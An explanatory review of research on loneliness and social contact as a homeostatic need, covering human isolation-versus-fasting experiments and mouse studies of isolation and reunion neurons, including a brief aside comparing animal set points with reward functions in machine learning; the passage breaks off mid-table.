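# Loneliness and Social Contact as a Homeostatic Need

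## What does it mean to call social contact a homeostatic need?

Social homeostasis is the hypothesis that the brain regulates the amount and quality of an animal's social contact around a preferred level, much as it regulates body temperature and food intake. If the hypothesis is right, too little contact produces an unpleasant state that drives the animal to seek company, and the drive fades once the animal has had enough. *Neural mechanisms of social homeostasis* (Matthews and Tye, 2019) gave the idea its present form, although psychologists had already been comparing loneliness with hunger for some years. Most of the direct evidence comes from mice and rats.

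To call social contact a homeostatic need is to claim that some mechanism measures it, compares the measurement with a preferred level, and acts on the difference. This goes further than saying that people enjoy company or suffer without it. People enjoy music, for example, but do not fall ill for lack of it. A diet short of iodine does make people ill, but they do not crave iodine, because nothing in the body prompts them to seek it when they run short.

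### Isolation, loneliness and solitude

Social isolation is an objective lack of contact with others, which an observer can measure by counting visits, calls or cage-mates. Loneliness is the unpleasant feeling that one's social contact falls short of what one wants. *Loneliness Across Phylogeny and a Call for Comparative Studies and Animal Models* (Cacioppo, Cacioppo and colleagues, 2015) traces this definition to psychologists Daniel Perlman and Letitia Peplau, who in 1981 described loneliness as a gap between the social relations a person desires and those they have. Earlier writers had treated loneliness as the direct result of an unmet need for intimacy. The gap definition made it easier to explain how someone can feel lonely in a marriage or a crowd.

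The same definition covers chosen solitude. A person who wants little company and gets little has no shortfall, and may spend a week alone contentedly. Psychologists call a standing preference for low social involvement introversion, and an introvert can still be lonely with less company than they want. Researchers usually measure loneliness with a questionnaire called the UCLA Loneliness Scale. *A unifying account of loss aversion and loneliness* describes its items as asking about such things as a lack of trusted confidants, mutual aid and acceptance. A high score therefore indicates a perceived shortfall in relationships, which may have little to do with hours spent alone. This difference also appears in health data. In a six-year study of older Americans that Cacioppo and colleagues report, lonelier people were more likely to die, and neither their health behaviours nor objective facts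 such as marital status and the nearness of friends or family could explain the association.

Tomova, Tye and Saxe (2019), in *The neuroscience of unmet social needs*, accept that no one can tell whether an animal subjectively feels lonely. Experimenters can isolate a mouse, but they can at most infer loneliness from how it then behaves. Social preferences, however, can be detected in behaviour and hormones. Cacioppo and colleagues cite experiments in which an hour apart from a mate raised the stress hormone cortisol in titi monkeys, which are monogamous, but not in squirrel monkeys, which are polygynous and show little preference for a particular partner. Separation from infants had the reverse effect, producing the hormonal stress response in squirrel monkey mothers but not in titi monkeys. The same separation was a deprivation for one species and apparently not much of one for the other,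 so predicting the response requires knowing how much contact the animal wants and from whom, as well as how much it gets.

### How homeostasis works

The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word homeostasis in the 1920s for the processes that keep conditions inside the body steady. Human body temperature, for example, has a preferred level, or set point, of about 37 °C. The body shivers to generate heat when it is colder than this and sweats to lose heat when it is warmer, and each response stops once the temperature returns to the set point.

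Hunger is a closer model for social contact, because an animal's body can make heat but the animal has to go and find food, and an unpleasant feeling helps drive it to do so. The hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, handles much of the control. *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, a 2025 mouse study led by Catherine Dulac of Harvard University, describes one population of neurons there that controls hunger and another that controls the fullness that ends a meal. The Transmitter's *Soft touch quells loneliness in mice* quotes Dulac describing such an arrangement as a "counter" that tells the animal how much food, water or sleep it has to make up. Such needs also compete. Matthews and Tye cite an experiment in which researchers switched on the hunger neurons of isolated mice, and the mice ate even when an unfamiliar mouse was present.

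Matthews and Tye's model takes three components from Cannon. A detector senses the amount and quality of an animal's social contact. A control centre compares that reading with the set point. An effector drives behaviour that corrects the difference, such as approaching others. In 2019 Matthews and Tye could only speculate about where each component lies in the brain, and they expected the set point to change with circumstances such as predators, mating prospects or offspring.

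One weakness of the analogy is that social contact has no unit of measurement comparable to degrees for temperature or concentration for blood sugar and salt. Duration is not enough, because an afternoon with a sister and an afternoon with a stranger may count very differently toward meeting the need. The model therefore has to include the quality of contact as well as its quantity, which makes it harder to test than a theory of thirst.

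### From the need to belong to social homeostasis

In psychology, the idea goes back to the need-to-belong hypothesis. In *The Need to Belong*, Baumeister and Leary (1995) proposed that people have a pervasive motive to form and maintain at least a minimum number of lasting, positive and significant relationships. They set out nine criteria for calling a motive fundamental. For example, it should operate in most circumstances, shape emotion and thought, appear in all people, and not derive from some other motive. Failing to satisfy it should also cause harm beyond passing distress, a criterion they use to separate needs from wants.

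One of the nine criteria is that the motive should produce behaviour aimed at satisfying it, and Baumeister and Leary expected that behaviour to show satiation and substitution. People who already have enough close relationships should care less about forming new ones (satiation), and one relationship should be able to partly replace another (substitution). In studies of women's prisons, inmates cut off from their families formed pretend ones, with some women playing parents and others playing children, husbands or grandparents. The replacement was only partial, since the same women went to great lengths to keep up ties with their real children outside. Remarriage also tends to reduce or remove the raised risk of illness and early death among divorced people, though there are other possible explanations. Baumeister and Leary called their conclusions on satiation and substitution tentative.

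Baumeister and Leary's hypothesis differs from social homeostasis in two respects. First, they propose that people need regular, mostly pleasant contact within a stable bond of mutual concern. Frequent contact with indifferent people would do little to meet this need, and a loving relationship with no meetings would also fall short. Gabriel (2020), in *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Baumeister and Leary's Seminal Paper*, describes how later work extended the need from close relationships to all kinds of social connection. Second, Baumeister and Leary describe a minimum, above which further relationships bring diminishing returns, whereas a set point implies that an animal can also have too much contact and will act to reduce it.

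John Cacioppo, a neuroscientist at the University of Chicago, supplied the comparison between loneliness and bodily needs. Low blood sugar triggers hunger, which motivates eating, and tissue damage triggers pain, which motivates people to protect the injured part. He and his colleagues argued that loneliness may likewise be a warning signal, triggered by a gap between the relationships people want and those they have, that prompts them to close the gap. The supporting argument is evolutionary. Fish at the edge of a shoal are more likely to be killed by predators, and an animal that finds isolation unpleasant has a reason to move back towards the middle. As Tomova and colleagues point out, seeing loneliness as a useful signal breaks with the view that it is simply a bad condition. The evolutionary argument makes a warning signal plausible, but it does not show that the signal works by comparison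 with a set point, since a plain dislike of being alone would also have kept the fish in the shoal.

Researchers studying ants, bees and termites already used the term social homeostasis to mean a colony's ability to keep its organisation when its surroundings or membership change. Matthews and Tye applied the term to the individual, so that the regulated quantity became one animal's social contact. They noted that company is associated with longer life in honeybees, ants, fruit flies, mice and rats, even in laboratories without predators. That is good evidence of a need in Baumeister and Leary's sense, though an animal could live longer in company without having any mechanism that monitors how much company it gets.

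The framework helped with the old puzzle of why oxytocin, a hormone that researchers associate with social bonding, sometimes rises during grief and separation, when the animal lacks that bonding. *Individual differences in social homeostasis* suggests that the rise makes sense as a compensatory response, part of an attempt to return to the set point.

### Four tests

If social contact is a homeostatic need, four things should be true of it.

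1. Wanting grows with deprivation: the longer an animal has gone without contact, the harder it should work to get some.
2. Wanting falls once contact returns, and falls because the need has been met.
3. Too much contact also prompts a correction.
4. The response is specific to contact and is not a general effect of stress.

The deprivation and satiation tests come from the study of food, water and sleep. For these needs, the 2025 mouse study describes restoring behaviour that matches the size of the deficit and stops when the deficit is gone. In Knowable Magazine's *Why we crave company*, Dulac calls the rebound after deprivation the hallmark of a homeostatic system. But a rebound is not enough to prove a homeostatic need, because a bored animal may also grow keener on anything new the longer it sits in a bare cage. A fall in wanting is ambiguous too, because animals tire and people run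 out of time. Baumeister and Leary saw this problem in their own evidence. Couples who fall in love see less of their friends, perhaps because the romance has satisfied the need or because they have less time.

Researchers can test whether social contact has a set point or only a minimum by giving an animal too much of it. Lee, Chen and Tye predict in *The neural circuitry of social homeostasis* that contact is pleasant when the animal has too little of it and unpleasant when it has too much. A later review, *Neural Mechanisms of Social Homeostasis: Dynamic Range Plasticity*, adds a range of social experience that the individual tolerates. The addition is sensible, but it makes the prediction harder to refute, because an experimenter who finds no reaction to extra contact may not have supplied enough of it.

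The hypothesis looks most open to challenge on specificity, the idea that isolation increases the desire for company in particular. Isolation raises stress hormones in several rodent species, and Tomova and colleagues list experiments in which isolated rodents drank more alcohol, took more morphine and ate more food. In one experiment, an hour a day of physical contact with another rat eliminated the extra morphine use. The rats may have been using the drug to make up for missing company, but it is equally possible that isolation is stressful and that both morphine and another rat relieve stress. Tomova and colleagues leave the question open. To settle it, an experiment has to offer isolated animals or people something other than company and test whether they want that more too. Ideally, it would also compare isolation with an unrelated stressor.

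### Dopamine, brain scans and reward functions

Much of the evidence concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain neurons release to signal to others. Most of the neurons that make it for the brain's reward circuit are in the midbrain, a short stretch at the top of the brainstem, particularly in two neighbouring areas called the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area (SN/VTA). Tomova and colleagues tie dopamine to wanting, the pull towards something, which can be strong even when getting the thing brings little enjoyment. Popular accounts often call dopamine the pleasure chemical, and Knowable Magazine comes close to this when it describes a dopamine system that "doles out pleasure and rewards". In rodents, Tomova and colleagues link the enjoyment of company to other chemistry, notably opioid receptors. The four tests are about wanting, so dopamine is a reasonable place to look.

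An animal may seek company because company is pleasant or because being alone is unpleasant, and we often can't tell which from its behaviour. In a standard experiment, mice or rats spend time with others in one place and alone in another, and afterwards prefer the place where they had company. Matthews and Tye observe that they could be attracted to that place, averse to the other, or both. For social contact to be a homeostatic need, at least part of the motivation to seek it must come from the lack of it.

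To look for signs of wanting in people, researchers use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), as in an experiment that compared a day alone with a day of fasting. The scanner detects changes in the oxygen content of blood, not dopamine or the firing of neurons. These changes follow local brain activity by a few seconds, and each point in the image combines the activity of a very large number of cells. A stronger signal in the SN/VTA when a lonely person looks at pictures of people laughing together is consistent with craving but not enough to identify it, because midbrain dopamine neurons respond to many things. Matthews and Tye report that one group of these neurons in mice responds to other mice, tasty food and unexpected electric shocks.

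In machine learning, "reward" has a narrower meaning. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what happens, and training adjusts the system's behaviour to increase the total. For example, the rule might give a chatbot one point each time a user approves of an answer. The chatbot need not feel anything, and under this rule the thousandth point counts as much as the first.

An animal that regulates its social contact has a set point, a level at which it stops looking for more. An AI system's reward for approval or connection has no such level unless its designers add one. Whether a system trained on such a reward would keep seeking approval without limit, and whether a set point would prevent this, depends partly on how the animal mechanism works and partly on what training does to the system.

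## Does a day alone make people crave company as fasting makes them crave food?

After ten hours alone in a room, most people say they feel lonelier and want company more than they did that morning. Their answers resemble those people give about food after ten hours of fasting. Brain scans provide some evidence that the two cravings share a signal in the midbrain, but it comes from one group of 40 people and is weaker than popular accounts suggest.

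### A day alone and a day without food

Lonely people may have differed from others before they became lonely, so surveying them cannot settle whether isolation causes craving. An experiment can instead take company away from people who normally have plenty of it. *Acute social isolation evokes midbrain craving responses similar to hunger* (Tomova, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes such an experiment with 40 healthy adults aged 18 to 40, most of them students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers excluded anyone who lived alone, scored high on the UCLA Loneliness Scale or had an unusually small social network. Participants had about 12 close relationships on average.

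Each participant came for three sessions, at least a day apart and in varying order. On the isolation day they stayed from 9 a.m. to 7 p.m. in a room with an armchair, a desk and a stocked fridge. They gave up their phones and laptops. They could do puzzles, draw, play Tetris or read documents the researchers had screened to exclude social content, which ruled out novels. On the fasting day they had only water for ten hours, but they stayed at home and could see other people. On the baseline day they lived as usual, and the researchers asked only that they not arrive hungry.

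At seven in the evening, participants lay in an fMRI scanner and looked at pictures of food, of people enjoying each other's company, and of flowers, which served as a pleasant control. The researchers matched the food and social pictures to each person's ten favourite foods and social activities. The social pictures showed strangers, partly because the midbrain responds to novelty and friends' faces would have been less novel than the pictures of food. After every three pictures, participants rated how much they wanted food or company, or how much they liked the flowers.

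Thirty-six of the 40 participants felt lonelier after isolation than before. On a scale from 0 to 100, craving for company averaged 66 after ten hours alone, and craving for food averaged 80 after ten hours without eating. Craving for company also varied more from person to person. Both days left people less happy and less comfortable than when they started.

The craving was fairly specific to what people had gone without. In the scanner after isolation, they rated their wish for company higher than on the baseline day and their wish for food lower. That counts against the idea that a day alone makes people want everything more, although the stocked fridge helps explain why they wanted food less.

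Some participants may have reported craving because it seemed the expected answer. They knew what they were missing, and they rated how much they craved it every two hours. This problem is hard to avoid with self-ratings. A midbrain response is harder to adjust to expectations, which is one reason to scan participants' brains as well.

### The midbrain

Tomova and colleagues predicted that the SN/VTA, the dopamine-rich part of the midbrain, would respond more to food after fasting and more to company after isolation. Experiments in mice had already linked midbrain dopamine neurons to isolation. The SN/VTA is hard to scan in people because it is small and close to an air-filled cavity that distorts the image, so the researchers located it in two ways.

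They took its boundaries from an anatomical atlas and registered their predictions for this atlas region in advance. They also defined a functional region for each person, using an extra task in which unfamiliar pictures meant that the participant could win a dollar and familiar ones meant that no money was at stake. The functional region consisted of the 100 points in the midbrain that responded most strongly to the unfamiliar pictures. The researchers treated results from it as exploratory. At most 30 of a person's 100 points lay inside the atlas region, and in some people none did.

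The table compares how strongly each region responded to pictures of food and of company, after subtracting its response to flowers. P is the probability of a difference at least this large if deprivation had no effect. Researchers usually call a value below 0.05 significant.

| Comparison | Atlas SN/VTA | Functional region |
|---|---|---|
| Food: after fasting against after isolation | Higher (P = 0.002) | Higher (P = 0.001) |
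| Company: after isolation against after fasting | No significant difference (P = 0.50) | Higher (P = 0.01) |
| Food: after fasting against baseline | No significant difference (P = 0.84) | No significant difference (P = 0.90) |
| Company: after isolation against baseline | No significant difference (P = 0.94) | No significant difference (P = 0.90) |
| Food: after isolation against baseline | Lower (P = 0.04) | Lower (P = 0.02) |
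| Company: after fasting against baseline | No significant difference (P = 0.58) | Lower, but short of significance (P = 0.07) |

The planned comparison of the two deprivation days therefore found the expected effect for food but not for company. Only the exploratory region responded more to company after isolation than after fasting. Shorter accounts tend to omit this distinction. NCCIH's *New Study Shows Similarities in Brain's Craving Responses*, a summary from a US government health centre that helped to fund the research, reports that the SN/VTA responded to food after fasting and to company after isolation. Responses in the two regions may well reflect much the same thing, since people with a strong response to company in one after isolation usually had a strong response in the other. Tomova and colleagues attribute the disagreement to uncertainty in the measurement. That is a fair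 reading, but it means the result for company depends on how one draws the region.

Isolation also did not raise the response to pictures of company above its level on an ordinary day. In the functional region, the response was 0.004 units above baseline after isolation and 0.05 units below baseline after fasting. Almost all of the difference between the two days came from people responding less to these pictures when they were hungry.

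Tomova and colleagues had not expected this pattern. They suggest that people are ordinarily interested in several rewards at once, and that going without one draws interest away from the others. A simpler explanation for the weaker response to food after isolation is that people had a fridge available that day, and people who have eaten enough respond less to pictures of food.

Midbrain responses did not detectably rise above baseline after a day alone, but this is weak evidence against the homeostatic view. They did not detectably rise after ten hours of fasting either, although the participants were certainly hungry. Earlier studies of food pictures similarly found stronger responses in hungry people than in people the researchers had carefully fed, but not reliably stronger than in people on a normal day. The baseline day was also a poor reference point, because nobody recorded what participants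 had eaten or whom they had seen before they came in.

### Craving ratings and patterns of activity

Two further analyses of the atlas region bear on whether its activity is related to wanting. One tested whether people who craved company more also had a stronger midbrain response to pictures of it.

After isolation, people with a stronger midbrain response tended to report more craving on the questionnaire they completed shortly before the scan (r = 0.36, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). A correlation of that size accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation between people. The response did not correlate with the ratings they gave inside the scanner a little later (r = 0.05). For food after fasting, the response correlated with the scanner ratings (r = 0.31) but not with the questionnaire (r = 0.05).

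Tomova and colleagues found no reliable difference in how the two measures of social craving related to midbrain activity, so the reversal may be noise. The measures correlated only modestly (r = 0.30), and neither is an obvious standard for judging the other.

Correlations also appeared on the days without isolation. On the baseline and fasting days, the midbrain response to company correlated with ratings in the scanner (r = 0.37 and 0.35). The response therefore seems to be related to how much a person wants company, whatever the reason. But these correlations reflect differences among people, so they do not show that isolation strengthened the signal in any individual.

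The other analysis used the pattern of activity across the region. Two events can produce the same average response while activating different points, so a shared pattern is better evidence of a shared process than a shared average. Using scans from the fasting day, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to tell the midbrain's response to pictures of food from its response to pictures of flowers. They then tested whether it could tell company from flowers in scans from the isolation day, though it had not been trained on any responses to company. If craving a meal and craving company produce similar patterns, the classifier should do better than chance.

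The classifier was right 54.2 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. With 36 blocks of pictures to sort for each person, that is about one and a half more correct answers than guessing would give. Averaged over 40 people, the result was very unlikely to be chance. But on the baseline day the same classifier was right 53.4 per cent of the time, which narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold, and the two accuracies did not differ significantly. The classifier also did about as well with food when people were not hungry. It may have picked up something common to attractive things, whether or not people have gone without them. When the researchers repeated the analysis without first blurring the brain images slightly, a routine step that reduces noise, the accuracy for company after isolation fell to 52.1 per cent and no longer passed the threshold.

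A more direct comparison, which measured the distance between patterns and left out the flowers, gave better support. The pattern for company after isolation was closer to the pattern for food after fasting than to the pattern for food on the baseline day (P = 0.025), as would be expected if wanting company and wanting food shared a common signal. The effect is modest, but it is the strongest evidence in the midbrain data for likening isolation to hunger.

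### The rest of the brain

Outside the midbrain, the brain's responses to the two cravings looked less alike. In the striatum, which receives much of the dopamine that the SN/VTA releases, the nucleus accumbens and the putamen responded more to food after fasting than after isolation. The caudate nucleus, also in the striatum, responded more to company after isolation than after fasting. In the cortex, the brain's outer layer, the anterior cingulate responded more to craved food and the orbitofrontal cortex more to craved company. A whole-brain search found no place where both effects passed the statistical threshold.

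This division is probably less clean than it sounds, because the nucleus accumbens also responded somewhat more to company after isolation (P = 0.04). That result narrowly missed the stricter limit of 0.017, which the researchers had set because they were testing three parts of the striatum, while the region's response to food easily passed it. None of the three parts showed activity that correlated with people's craving ratings.

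In 2026 two of the original data's features received another look. Defendini, Tomova and Koban (2026), in *The Neurobiological Craving Signature (NCS) predicts social craving*, applied a map of the whole brain that Koban and others had developed from scans of people craving drugs and food. The map gives each point in the brain a weight. Multiplying the response at every point by its weight and adding up the products gives one number:

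score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where x is the response at a point and w its weight. A higher score means that the scan looks more like the scans of people who reported strong craving. Because the weights came from different people and did not involve pictures of company, the map could not have adapted itself to the new data.

Scores rose with people's ratings of how much they wanted company (P = 0.039) and food (P = 0.026), but were unrelated to their ratings of how much they liked flowers. Defendini and colleagues take this to mean that the map measures craving rather than pleasantness. The comparison is not quite fair, because participants were not asked whether they craved flowers. Unlike the midbrain response, scores were also higher than on the baseline day, both for pictures of company after isolation (P = 0.017) and for pictures of food after fasting (P = 0.020).

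Defendini and colleagues reanalyzed scans from 30 of the original 40 participants, so their result is not an independent replication. If those people were unusually responsive on their isolation days, or if something else about the day in the laboratory affected them, both analyses would have the same error. The reanalysis adds a method that combines information from many regions and is therefore more sensitive than testing regions one at a time.

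The two measures also differed in which comparison showed an effect. In the functional midbrain region, the response to company after isolation was higher than after fasting but no higher than at baseline. The whole-brain score after isolation was higher than at baseline but not significantly higher than after fasting. A signal specific to missing company should distinguish the isolation day from both other days, and neither measure clearly did. Defendini and colleagues suggest that the midbrain acts as a gate that damps responses to whatever a person does not currently need, while the whole-brain score more closely reflects the experience of craving. Their explanation fits the data, but they proposed it after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new people.

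### From a brain response to a craving

Midbrain dopamine neurons respond to many things, so activity there need not mean craving. For the functional region, the researchers selected points that responded to new pictures and the chance of a dollar. A response there to pictures of company might mean that people craved company, or that the pictures had become more noticeable to someone who had seen no one all day. Tomova and colleagues acknowledge that attention could affect responses when people merely look at pictures, but think this is unlikely to explain the SN/VTA activity.

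Isolation may change how people respond to others in ways that have little to do with wanting company. Emily Towner and colleagues found that a few hours alone made adolescents more alert to threats (University of Cambridge, *Time alone heightens threat alert in teenagers*). A person on guard may well respond strongly to unfamiliar faces. The pictures in the scanner showed cheerful groups, which makes vigilance a less likely explanation, but the scans alone cannot rule it out.

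It would help to test whether isolated people will spend effort or money to get company, which Tomova and colleagues note they did not measure. Experimenters test wanting in animals this way, and politeness is less likely to distort the results than it is to distort answers to a questionnaire.

A later experiment, also led by Tomova, partly did this. In *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning*, adolescents aged 16 to 19 spent about four hours alone and then decided whether to take on an effortful task for a reward. They decided faster than in a baseline session, especially when the reward was high and the setting was social. They also learned more from positive feedback. The extra speed in the social setting suggests a wish for social reward in particular, but a greater readiness to pursue and learn from rewards is broader than a craving for company.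 Isolated rodents similarly take more drugs and eat more food. The adolescents' behaviour therefore suggests a somewhat less specific effect than the adults' ratings did.

### Energy and fatigue after eight hours alone

Participants in the 2020 experiment fasted at home but spent their isolation in an unfamiliar laboratory room, so the room might have caused some of the effects attributed to isolation. In *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues (2023) removed this difference by having thirty women aged 18 to 33 spend three separate eight-hour days in the same laboratory room in Vienna. On the baseline day, the women had four meals and four half-hour calls with friends or family. On the isolation day they had only the meals, and on the food-deprivation day only the calls. The researchers did not scan the women's brains.

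On the isolation day, the wish for company again rose above baseline, by 14 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and loneliness rose by 13 points. Going without food raised the desire for food by 35 points. Even after allowing for how much each rating normally varied, fasting affected hunger and the desire for food nearly twice as much as going without calls affected loneliness and the desire for contact.

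The women did not want food more when isolated or company more when hungry. Since the room, activities and daily routine were alike throughout, this is the best evidence so far that a short period alone produces a specific desire for company. That desire also grew during isolation, by nearly 4 points an hour, as the homeostatic view predicts for a deepening deficit.

The women felt less energetic and more tired on both the isolation day and the fasting day than at baseline. Stijovic and colleagues found that the data favoured no difference between the two deprivations, by odds of about nine to one for fatigue and about four to one for energy. The similarity is striking because only fasting deprives the body of calories. Boredom explained only part of isolation's effect on energy and fatigue.

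Fasting had some effects that isolation did not. It lowered the women's mood, calm and sense of control, and slowed their hearts. Neither fasting nor isolation raised the stress hormone cortisol or made the women feel more stressed. The lack of a stress response is useful for the hypothesis because a desire for company that rises while stress stays level is probably not just a search for relief from stress. However, the women knew exactly when their isolation would end, and someone who did not know might respond differently.

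It is unclear why a day without conversation should be tiring. Stijovic and colleagues suggest that lowered energy is part of the homeostatic response, or that isolated people use up energy by staying on guard. Another idea is that the body uses less energy in company. Masalha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Social Physiology*, found that people's blood sugar rose less and recovered faster after a dose of carbohydrate when they were with others than when they were alone, with similar benefits when people were cold or under stress. This can hardly explain the result from Vienna, though, because the women there sat alone in the room on all three days and any company they had was by phone or video.

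Results from daily life were more mixed. Stijovic and colleagues also followed 87 adults in Austria, Italy and Germany during the COVID-19 lockdown of spring 2020, sending questions to their phones several times a day. People felt lonelier on days without any social interaction, as the researchers had predicted. But contrary to the prediction, they wanted contact slightly less than on other days, and the drop was largest in the most sociable people. Only people who lived alone or were especially sociable had less energy on days without interaction.

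This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, although it seems to contradict both the hypothesis and the laboratory result. In the laboratory the researchers decided who would be alone, but during the lockdown people partly decided for themselves. Someone who wakes up tired and wants to see nobody will tend to spend the day without interaction and then report a low desire for contact, in which case the low desire would have caused the isolation. Stijovic and colleagues raise a similar possibility, and also suggest that loneliness itself can make people withdraw. The field study cannot separate these explanations, and it provides no evidence for the hypothesis either.

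### How far the comparison with hunger holds

Socially connected adults in both Massachusetts and Vienna reported wanting company more after eight to ten hours without it, but not wanting food more. The brain results have less support because no independent laboratory seems to have repeated the scanner experiment as of October 2026. Tomova is also an author of the Vienna study, the 2026 reanalysis and the work on adolescents' reward seeking. That is no reason to distrust these studies, but a replication by researchers who had no part in the original would be stronger evidence than another analysis of the same 40 people.

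"Similar to hunger" can mean at least two things: that isolation and fasting feed into a common signal that makes whatever is missing more attractive, or that being isolated is the same kind of state as being hungry. The data give some support to a common signal, chiefly the resemblance between midbrain patterns for craved food and craved company and the success of a map built on drug and food craving. They are evidence against a single state, because isolation produced a weaker and more variable craving than fasting did, had little effect on mood in the Vienna study, and involved partly different areas of the striatum and cortex.

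A common signal would show that the desire for company is strong, but not that the brain regulates company around a set point. The map that Defendini and colleagues used came partly from drug users, and few people think the body has a set point for a drug such as cocaine.

People may also differ in how readily they crave anything. Among Tomova and colleagues' participants, those who craved food more after fasting also tended to crave company more after isolation (r = 0.64), the strongest correlation among the craving ratings. Some people may react more strongly to any deprivation, or they may habitually choose high numbers on rating scales. Participants who were already lonelier responded less to company after isolation, which one would not expect from a simple comparison with hunger.

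The sample also matters. The students had a dozen close relationships, so they lost a great deal of contact when they spent ten hours alone in a room, and they had volunteered to do so for 350 dollars. For many older people who live alone, those ten hours would be an ordinary day. If the set point for social contact adjusts to circumstances, they should respond less strongly, but neither laboratory experiment included such people.

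The largest gap is in evidence on satiation. Both laboratory experiments took company away and measured the desire for it, but neither then restored company and measured whether the desire fell. The closest test was the baseline day in Vienna, when four half-hour calls made the desire for contact rise more slowly than it did in isolation. It still rose by about one and a half points an hour, whereas four meals kept the desire for food from rising at all. Calls with friends may not satisfy the desire for contact very well, or half an hour may be too short. Tomova and colleagues describe the amount and kind of social interaction needed to end the craving as a vital question.

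After the isolation scan, a member of the research team chatted with each participant about the day, and the participant then went home to at least one other person. The researchers could have asked participants afterwards how much they still wanted company, but they did not.

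## How does a mouse brain register being alone and being reunited?

The mouse hypothalamus contains neurons that are active while a mouse is alone and fall quiet when a cagemate returns. Nearby neurons show the opposite pattern. Researchers at Harvard University described both groups in 2025. Switching these neurons on or off could make a mouse with plenty of company seek more of it, or reduce an isolated mouse's interest in its cagemates. The researchers also reunited isolated mice with their cagemates and measured how quickly their interest in company faded, which the experiments on people had not done.

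### An unpleasant state that promotes approach

Dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe, a cell cluster in the brainstem, were an earlier candidate for a signal of isolation. In *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, Matthews, Nieh and colleagues (2016) kept mice alone for 24 hours and found, in brain slices, that the excitatory connections onto these neurons were stronger than in mice from shared cages. Moving a whole group to a new cage had no such effect, so a change of surroundings does not explain the result. Isolation had no detectable effect on the connections onto dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area (VTA), part of the region that Tomova and colleagues later scanned in people.

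Among isolated mice, the connections were stronger in those that had lived with more cagemates. The number of former cagemates accounted for about half of the variation in strength, though in only 15 recordings. This fits the idea that the brain compares present company with what the animal is used to, since a mouse from a fuller cage has lost more company.

To find out what the neurons do, the researchers used optogenetics, in which chosen neurons make a light-sensitive protein and light from an optical fibre switches them on or off. When light switched the raphe neurons on, mice spent more time near a young mouse under a wire cup. This does not seem to be because the neurons signal the pleasure of company. Mice would not work to have them stimulated, though they will work for stimulation of their VTA dopamine neurons. They also avoided the part of a chamber where the raphe neurons had been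 stimulated.

That combination resembles hunger, which is unpleasant and draws an animal towards food. If the raphe neurons produce a similar state, stimulating them should be unpleasant for a mouse that is alone and should draw it towards other mice when they are present. Both effects occurred. Switching the neurons off had no detectable effect on mice living in groups, but in mice that had spent a day alone, it reduced the time they spent near another mouse. The neurons therefore seem to matter mainly when a mouse has been without company.

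The timing fits a signal of need less well, because such a signal should be high while the mouse is alone and fall when company arrives. Matthews and colleagues instead recorded a burst of activity when an isolated mouse first touched a young mouse. The burst was larger than in mice from shared cages or in isolated mice that met a new object. This looks more like heightened attention to company than a running measure of how long the mouse has gone without it.

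The unpleasantness also probably does not cause mice to seek company. The raphe neurons project to several regions, and in *Separable dorsal raphe dopamine projections mimic the facets of a loneliness-like state*, Lee, Matthews and colleagues (2025) stimulated three of these pathways one at a time in male mice. Stimulating the pathway to the central amygdala made mice more sociable without making them avoid the place where it happened. Stimulating a pathway to another part of the amygdala produced avoidance, and stimulating a third, to the neighbouring bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, increased exploration. The avoidance was only just statistically significant (P = 0.046), and about half of the neurons that reach the central amygdala also reach the bed nucleus, so the pathways are not fully separate. Still, the experiment suggests that the brain produces the bad feeling and the urge for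 company in parallel, and that the urge does not depend on the feeling.

Matthews and colleagues also found that dominant mice reacted more strongly to having these neurons switched on or off. They suggested that dominant mice value company more, and that the neurons therefore reflect how isolation feels to the animal and not just the absence of other mice. This link with subjective loneliness remains a conjecture, because the correlations came from groups of 11 to 17 mice, and Lee and colleagues found no significant relation between rank and either the avoidance or the extra exploration.

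### Rebound after isolation

For *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, the Harvard team first studied behaviour. They took adult female mice from cages they shared with their sisters and housed them alone for up to five days. On the first, third and fifth days, each mouse met one of its sisters for ten minutes. The researchers timed how long the isolated mouse spent approaching, sniffing, grooming or crawling under her. They used any increase from before isolation, called the social rebound, as a measure of need.

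Rebound grew with the length of isolation, both over the first 12 hours and over the following days, up to day five. Mice isolated for seven or ten days showed no more rebound than those isolated for five. During a reunion, the mice's interest in social contact gradually declined, and an hour together was enough to satisfy the need built up over five days alone.

The researchers also tested other explanations, including anxiety and boredom. Isolated mice did not spend more time investigating a plastic tube or a rubber toy mouse, and they were no more anxious than other mice in two standard tests. Isolation also reduced their preference for strangers over cagemates, whereas boredom should make an animal seek novelty. The isolated mice seemed to want their group back, since isolation made them prefer a chamber with three cagemates to a chamber with one.

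### Isolation neurons and reunion neurons

The team then looked for the source of the rebound in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus involved in social behaviour. A miniature microscope attached to the mouse's head recorded flashes of fluorescence from individual neurons as they became active. Some neurons were active while the mouse was alone, fell quiet soon after a cagemate entered and became active again when she left. Others were silent during isolation and active during the reunion. The researchers called the two groups isolation neurons and reunion neurons.

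The researchers sorted the neurons by their response to a cagemate's arrival, so the contrast between isolation and reunion neurons at that moment is partly true by definition. Their relation to need is more informative. In both of the strains studied closely, stronger activity in the isolation neurons went with a stronger rebound, while reunion neurons showed no such relation. After a five-minute visit, the overall pattern of activity took minutes to return to its earlier state. It returned faster in mice with a strong rebound, as one might expect if a short visit had done little to satisfy them.

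Optogenetics then allowed the researchers to control the neurons directly:

| Intervention | Effect on contact | Effect on place preference |
|---|---|---|
| Switching isolation neurons on in group-housed mice | More contact | Mice avoided the place |
| Switching isolation neurons off after isolation | Less rebound | Not reported |
| Switching reunion neurons on in group-housed mice | No change | Mice preferred the place |
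| Switching reunion neurons on after isolation | Less rebound | Not reported |
| Switching reunion neurons off during reunion | No increase in rebound | Not reported |

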